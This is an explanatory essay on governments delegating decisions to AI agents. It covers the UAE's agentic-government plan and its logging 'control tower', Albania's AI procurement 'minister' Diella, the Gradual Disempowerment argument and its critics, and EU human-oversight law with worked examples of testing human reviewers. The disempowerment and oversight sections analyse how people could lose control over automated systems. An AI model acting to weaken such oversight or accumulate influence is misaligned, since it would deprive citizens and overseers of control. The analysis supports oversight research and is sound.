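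The cabinet also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, with separate programmes for leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and people who will train others. An online platform is meant to tailor lessons to each person's job. In late November, the government was still developing the platform and had signed up nine technology companies to help with the training, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). These companies know the tools well, but they sell AI services and have little commercial reason to teach officials when not to use them.

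Official descriptions of AI's role vary. In April, Sheikh Mohammed said AI could run a series of actions "without human intervention" and would become the government's "executive partner". On X he wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), an official account of a briefing on 12 May, describes agents "making decisions independently" but also quotes Sheikh Mohammed as saying "Our teams are leading". By August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", which ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes to Huda Al Hashimi, a senior cabinet official.

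These statements are compatible if people set the goals and limits while agents decide individual cases. That would put a human on the loop at most. But "human leads" could also mean that an official approves every decision, which would make the plan much less radical.

Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, said in October that the government had mapped all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. The 50% target therefore requires converting about five in every seven of the services the government considers suitable. If each ministry has to reach 50% by itself, a ministry with mostly high-risk services would have to miss the target or lower its estimate of the risk.

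Al Olama also called any decision by an agent that affects someone's livelihood "a red line", and gave some document renewals as an example of low-risk work. Yet the first federal agents cover procurement and tax auditing, where a lost contract or a wrong tax bill can ruin a small business. An agent that sets the tax bill crosses the red line, though one that collects invoices for an auditor probably doesn't.

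### What the government has measured so far

The state news agency, WAM, published a progress report, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), six months after the announcement. The figures from WAM and Gulf News fall into two groups.

| Result | Level of government | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI on the TAMM platform | Abu Dhabi | Counted by the government |
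| 16 of 21 services converted at the electricity and water authority | Dubai | Counted by the authority |
| First trade licence renewed by an AI agent | Ajman | One transaction reported |
| Agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support | Federal | Launched, according to Gulf News; WAM says only "announcing" |
| "Control tower" that logs every agent's actions | Federal | Built, according to the minister |
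| 50% of services and operations converted | Federal | Target for 2028 |

All the numerical results measure how much services are used, and they come from individual emirates, while the 50% target applies to the federal government. WAM does not give error rates, a comparison of waiting times or the share of federal services converted so far. The UAE has therefore shown that its agencies can launch such services and that people use them, but it has not published evidence that decisions are better or cheaper.

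Counts of converted services can also mislead. Thirteen of the Dubai authority's 16 are services supported by one system for matching payments, which is closer to one change than to 13. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, says that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists, particularly simple ones with many users. He thinks fully autonomous decisions in complex areas are much harder. The government could therefore meet its target without giving agents much authority.

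The control tower is the most promising safeguard. Every federal agent has to connect to it, and both people and AI systems audit the logs. If an agent wrongly rejects an application, investigators should be able to find out what it did. This is better than the US Department of Transportation's policy of deleting prompts after seven days. But people can read only a tiny fraction of such logs, so they would need to see a random sample as well as those the auditing software flags.

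### Rating officials on how fast they adopt AI

Sheikh Mohammed said the government would assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies partly on how quickly they carry out the change. Suppose a permit office receives 10,000 applications a month, and its staff get 2% wrong. An AI agent deployed today would get 3% wrong, but two more months of testing would reduce this to 1%.

| Choice | Wrong decisions over the next year |
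| --- | --- |
| Launch today | 3,600 |
| Test for two months, then launch | 400 by staff + 1,000 by the agent = 1,400 |

Waiting prevents 2,200 wrong decisions, assuming that nobody would have repaired the agent after an early launch. But an official rated on speed loses two months by waiting, while the errors from an early launch harm the applicants. The official has even less reason to refuse a system altogether, because a justified refusal adds nothing to the adoption figures.

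The same pressure can weaken checks after the launch. A ministry that requires a person to approve each decision will look slower and less automated than one that removes the approval. Human review also became less common at the software company that set out to double its output, though the extra code would have strained reviewers even without a target.

The UAE plan has some safeguards. According to The National, the ratings also cover quality of implementation and mastery of AI, though the government has not said how much each counts. In August the government issued design rules that include getting a customer's consent before an agent acts, and in October it opened a laboratory where ministries test services before launch. But each minister or agency head leads the team that sets the targets and indicators for their own organisation's change, so the people with most to gain from a good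 result help choose how to measure it. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, claims that agencies had only 90 days to redesign and launch a first service. That would leave little time for testing, but the post is weak evidence and gets the date of the original announcement wrong.

Rewarding speed can also counter the selfish reasons officials often have to avoid new systems. A failed launch can damage a career, while a paper process that has always been slow rarely does. The UAE could keep the pressure to modernise while also rating officials on errors and successful complaints, though someone outside the ministry would have to count the errors. It could also give officials credit for documented decisions not to use an agent.

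### Albania's virtual minister for procurement

Albania has given an AI system a grander title than any in the Emirati plan, though its role is much narrower. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

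Diella's legal status is unclear. The German broadcaster DW describes Diella as officially a cabinet minister. But when journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets. Analysts quoted there say Begaj's mandate gave Rama authority over Diella's creation and functioning. The government has never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In the UAE, by contrast, Al Olama says the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen.

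There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. In September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. In November, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. According to the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, Diella is supposed to assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand.

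Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to commit wrongdoing. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha is suing over the use of her face and voice. According to DW, she says she agreed to let a chatbot use them for one year and was never told about the minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

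The corruption case exposes the main flaw in Rama's original promise, which is that the people who configure the software can still be bribed. If an official writes a tender that requires a certificate only one company holds, a program that applies the rules correctly will award that company the contract every time. Diella might still help by spotting such requirements, and it could be tested on old tenders that courts have found to be rigged. Rama says that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU, which provides a rough baseline. A fall in the Albanian share after Diella starts work would be encouraging, though companies can fake competition by arranging a second, losing bid.

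### What happens if every institution does this

In April 2026, the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million work hours a year after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*.

Each plan of this kind can look reasonable by itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many of them together could permanently deprive people of influence over their societies, even if no AI system malfunctions or tries to seize power. Applied to governments, the argument runs as follows:

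1. Governments serve people's interests partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police.
2. AI can replace much of that work and the tax revenue that comes from it.
3. A government that needs people less can ignore them at less cost, and protests and votes lose some of their force.
4. Governments and companies that keep people in charge fall behind rivals that don't, so each has a reason to delegate even if all of them would be better off had nobody done so.
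5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules.
6. Eventually people cannot change the outcome, and in the worst case they cannot secure food, land or energy for themselves.

The first step has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely off oil or similar income, need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. They also note that even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to obey, while an automated force would not refuse an order.

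But people can have influence without being useful to the state. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet elected governments are very careful not to upset them, because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. These examples don't refute the argument, since pensioners live among working relatives who also vote, Norway still depends on its people's work and taxes, and no country has yet tried to do without most of its people's labour. They do suggest that strong elections can make up for some loss of economic importance. The UAE has less of that protection, because its voters choose only half of a national council that advises the government.

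### Whether competition forces governments to delegate

The fourth step is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. Suppose two states can keep people in charge or delegate to AI, and score the results for their populations as follows, with the first state's score given first:

| | Second state keeps people | Second state delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
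| **First state keeps people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First state delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 2 each instead of the 3 each would get if both kept people in charge. This result depends heavily on the payoff of 1 for a state that keeps people in charge while its rival delegates. If that payoff were 2.5, a state would do better to keep people in charge once its rival had delegated, and the two would no longer both delegate.

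That disadvantage varies a great deal with the work. An army that takes days to choose targets may lose to one that takes minutes, and a company with higher costs can go bankrupt. A country that renews driving licences by hand is slower, but its licence office has no competitor to lose customers to. Competition therefore explains delegation well in war and business, but less well in most ministry work.

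The UAE's reasons are mixed. Its leaders talk mainly about being the first government to do this, which sounds more like ambition than fear of falling behind. But Al Olama, speaking about international limits on AI, said that signing up when an adversary doesn't "puts you at a disadvantage". Manish Ranjan, an analyst quoted by Computer Weekly, expects neighbouring Gulf states to feel compelled to match the plan.

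Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a ruler might want AI systems even without a rival to compete with, because systems that work as intended do not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Some of the same qualities made Diella attractive as a way to fight corruption. For governments, these qualities may be a stronger reason to delegate than competition.

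### Whether people would stop it

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that people will fail to reverse the process. They have already reversed several handovers. Australia ended Robodebt in 2019, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, and Europe's aviation regulator set aside its plans for single-pilot cruise.

Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism in general terms in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the conflict, organised opposition and changes of attitude that usually accompany a new technology. He expects that fear or hope about advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

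Jedlička is right that the scenario gives opposition too small a part, but he overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, strikes and protest, and explain why each might fail. A union has less power when an employer can replace its members, and a government with automated surveillance can break up a protest before it grows. Jedlička shows that more outcomes are possible than they describe, but not that resistance would succeed. Some of those outcomes, such as violent conflict over AI, could be bad in other ways.

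The reversals in Australia, California and Europe are also easier than the kind the argument requires. Officials and judges had the power to act and, in each case, a specific harm or danger to point to. A slow loss of influence might produce no comparable event. Services could improve every year while fewer people knew how to run them, and by the time a government wanted to take a task back, it might have no trained staff left. This skill loss, which Bainbridge described, would make reversal difficult on the scale of a whole state, although a country that kept some trained people and working manual procedures could still do it.

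Another response to the danger is to focus on income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the remedy would be to manage AI's spread and ensure that people's needs are still met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people stop paying taxes and live on government payments, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing them. Payments could prevent poverty, but people would also need secure political rights to stop a later government from withdrawing the payments.

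Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and governments will try to avoid it. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process. Their most practical proposal is to measure it, for instance by tracking how large a role AI plays in policymaking and legal processes. The UAE's control tower could supply some of these figures for a whole government, if officials published how many decisions agents make, how often people overturn them, and how many services staff could still run without the agents.

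## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions. The European Union already has two laws with this aim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, but the article does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

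### Which systems it covers, and from when

Article 14 applies to the two kinds of system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It also lists deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

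Article 14 will not directly cover much of the automation described in earlier sections. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not apply to Maven even if a European army used it. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, to which lawmakers plan to add similar requirements. Programs that write software or draft regulations are on neither of the Act's lists of high-risk systems. Article 14 should cover software that reads mammograms, because it is a medical device. It probably would not cover a copy of Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

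Lawmakers postponed the requirement in July 2026:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. The technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. This is a fair reason for a delay, but in the meantime people have to do without the protection.

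Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 for longer, because a company that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch early to avoid Article 14 and would then have a reason not to improve its product, though few AI companies can leave a product unchanged for long.

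### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

The first two paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 14* require the provider to design the software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a manager rejecting everyone who scores below 50 without reading their applications.

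The third paragraph requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build it into the software, specify steps for the supermarket to take, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | Example for a recruiter |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice faults | Knows that the software often misreads foreign certificates |
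| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a low score can make a good application look worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of success or a better result than 70% of applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interviews someone with a low score |
| Intervene or stop the system | Suspends the scoring when it starts rejecting unusually many people |

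The provider must enable recruiters to remain aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that recruiters resist it. Recruiters must also be able to override a score, though Article 14 sets no standard for how well they do so.

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception allows the second check to be dropped where it may be needed most.

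### What the employer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software, suspend its use if it has reason to think the software poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the software.

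The supermarket can still organise its own staff, and neither article limits how many applications a recruiter can review in an hour. The provider can put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but it cannot stop a manager from allowing one minute per application. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The word "support" in Article 26 might help if courts interpret it to include enough time for each review.

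The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now need only take measures to support that understanding, and do not have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The separate duty to appoint competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

### Decisions that a computer makes alone

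Article 22 of the GDPR already gives the supermarket's applicants some protection. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person explicitly consents, but the organisation must then usually let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 applies whether or not the program counts as AI.

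The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a recruiter could click "approve" on a list of rejections without reading the applications. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance meant to close it, which requires more than a "token gesture". Under the same guidance, a decision may count as automated if people agree with the software too often. The agreement rate is a poor test, because an ideal recruiter would agree 98% of the time with software that is right 98% of the time, and would be hard to distinguish from someone who approves everything.

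The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, people could be left without an explanation, since the lender may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to say.

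By the same reasoning, if the supermarket interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the software company's score probably counts as the decision for everyone else. But the court did not specify how much influence a score must have before a lender or an employer draws on it "strongly".

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law lets software make most significant decisions alone, provided that the organisation informs the person, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The tighter restrictions now mainly protect sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The British text is clearer than the EU's in one respect, because it treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so clicking to approve the software's output without considering it is not enough.

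The British approach in effect moves human review from before the decision to after a complaint. This saves work because staff examine only disputed cases. It can serve people well when they can see the mistake, as when a benefits office gets their wages wrong, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the software misread the form. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and may already have been harmed by the time they get an answer.

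### Green's argument that oversight rules make matters worse

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand it, and consider all the relevant information themselves.

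Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. In one study he cites, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

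Green's second argument is that oversight rules legitimise systems that agencies should not use. If officials can point to a human reviewer, they have less need to fix or abandon a faulty algorithm. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

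The first argument is too broad, because the Wisconsin bail judges and about a tenth of those in the mid-Atlantic city did better than their formulas. Results differ so much between places that lawmakers cannot assume either that oversight will work or that it will fail.

The second argument is harder to test. Green gives examples of officials using human review to defend an algorithm, but these do not show what would have happened without an oversight rule. Some agencies might have dropped the algorithm, and others might have used it with no reviewer.

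### Testing the reviewer before using the system

Green does not want agencies simply to remove the reviewer. He proposes that they first justify using an algorithm at all, which would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become. For other uses, the right arrangement depends on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

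| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

Before having people and the algorithm work together, the agency would have to show that this improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, followed by tests with the officials who would use the system. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

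This procedure would have forced the Australian government to defend income averaging before it sent out debt notices. It would also delay good systems, and officials would keep making the mistakes that those systems would prevent. Green would limit the procedure to high-stakes decisions. An agency could also shorten it by testing the system and its staff on old cases while the public considers the proposal.

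### The operator who takes the blame

Oversight also affects who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The nearest operator can be blamed even if they had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the death in Tempe, for instance, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

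Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the system, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had given them a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

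Accountability is still one of the better reasons to have a person oversee a machine. A named official can explain a decision, apologise and lose their job, which gives them a motive to be careful. But holding the official responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

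### Why a person may be worth having even if accuracy does not improve

People who lose a job or a benefit may want to explain something the form had no room for, and to hear a reason they can dispute. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on oversight for focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

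A human decision may be no easier to contest than an automated one. Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion differed by race among defendants with the same risk score. The state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should include the condition that would have reversed it. A recruiter might write, "No forklift licence; would interview with one." An applicant who has the licence can then prove it.

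A person may also notice a rare, serious failure that average accuracy does not capture. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes.

Suppose that recruiters at the supermarket normally wrongly reject 20 applicants a month by overruling correct scores. Once every four years, a software fault starts wrongly rejecting 300 applicants a month. If the recruiters notice it after one month rather than six, they prevent 1,500 wrong rejections, more than the 960 they add over the four years. If the fault occurs only once in ten years, they add 2,400 over that time, so reviewing every application causes more wrong rejections than it prevents.

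An analyst who compares rejection rates each month might find the same fault without reviewing individual applications. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. The possibility of rare failures therefore justifies having someone monitor the system, but not necessarily approve every decision.

### A hiring system with tested oversight

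According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on the people, the technology and the organisation around them, including the time available and clear responsibilities. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the supermarket has trained its recruiters and given them an override button, but it would take an experiment to show whether they find any errors.

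Suppose that the supermarket receives 6,000 applications a month, interviews 600 people, and can spare 120 hours of recruiters' time for checking scores. If the recruiters check everything, they have 72 seconds for each application. If a proper check takes eight minutes, they can do 900. They could divide these as follows:

- 500 applications with scores near the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely to change the result;
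- 200 chosen at random from the other rejections, to find mistakes that nobody expected;
- 100 that applicants have asked them to reconsider;
- 100 test files with known answers.

The recruiters also need information that helps them tell good scores from bad ones. Lumbroso cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while a source they could check helped them tell the difference. The software should therefore point to the line in the application where it looked for a licence. Recruiters could also make a first judgement before they see the score.

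Authority means that a recruiter can invite a low-scoring applicant to an interview without asking a manager, and that agreeing with the software takes as much paperwork as disagreeing. Somebody also needs the power to suspend the software. That person should see monthly rejection rates for different groups of applicants and should not have targets for how quickly the supermarket fills its vacancies.

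The test files would come from old applications in which documents clearly show whether the person met the job's requirements. They cannot test subtler judgements, such as who would make the best colleague. Of the 100 files, 50 would carry a wrong score and 50 a correct one. If recruiters fix 30 of the wrong scores and wrongly change two of the correct ones, their catch rate is 60% and their wrong-override rate is 4%. If the software wrongly scores 15% of applications near the cut-off, and recruiters do equally well on real files, their review lowers the error rate to 9.4%.

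One month of testing is too little to be sure that the recruiters help. With only 50 correctly scored files in the test, the recruiters could be wrongly overriding as many as about 13% of correct scores, in which case their review would raise the error rate to about 17%. Six months of similar results would be enough to show that they help. The supermarket could collect most of this evidence before launch from past applications, as Green recommends, and then continue testing in case the recruiters become less careful.

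This arrangement takes 120 hours a month, compared with 800 if recruiters spent eight minutes on every application, so the supermarket would still save most of the recruiters' time. Article 14 does not require any such test, but the technical standards whose lateness helped delay the law could require providers and employers to measure both rates before they claim that people can "effectively" oversee a system.
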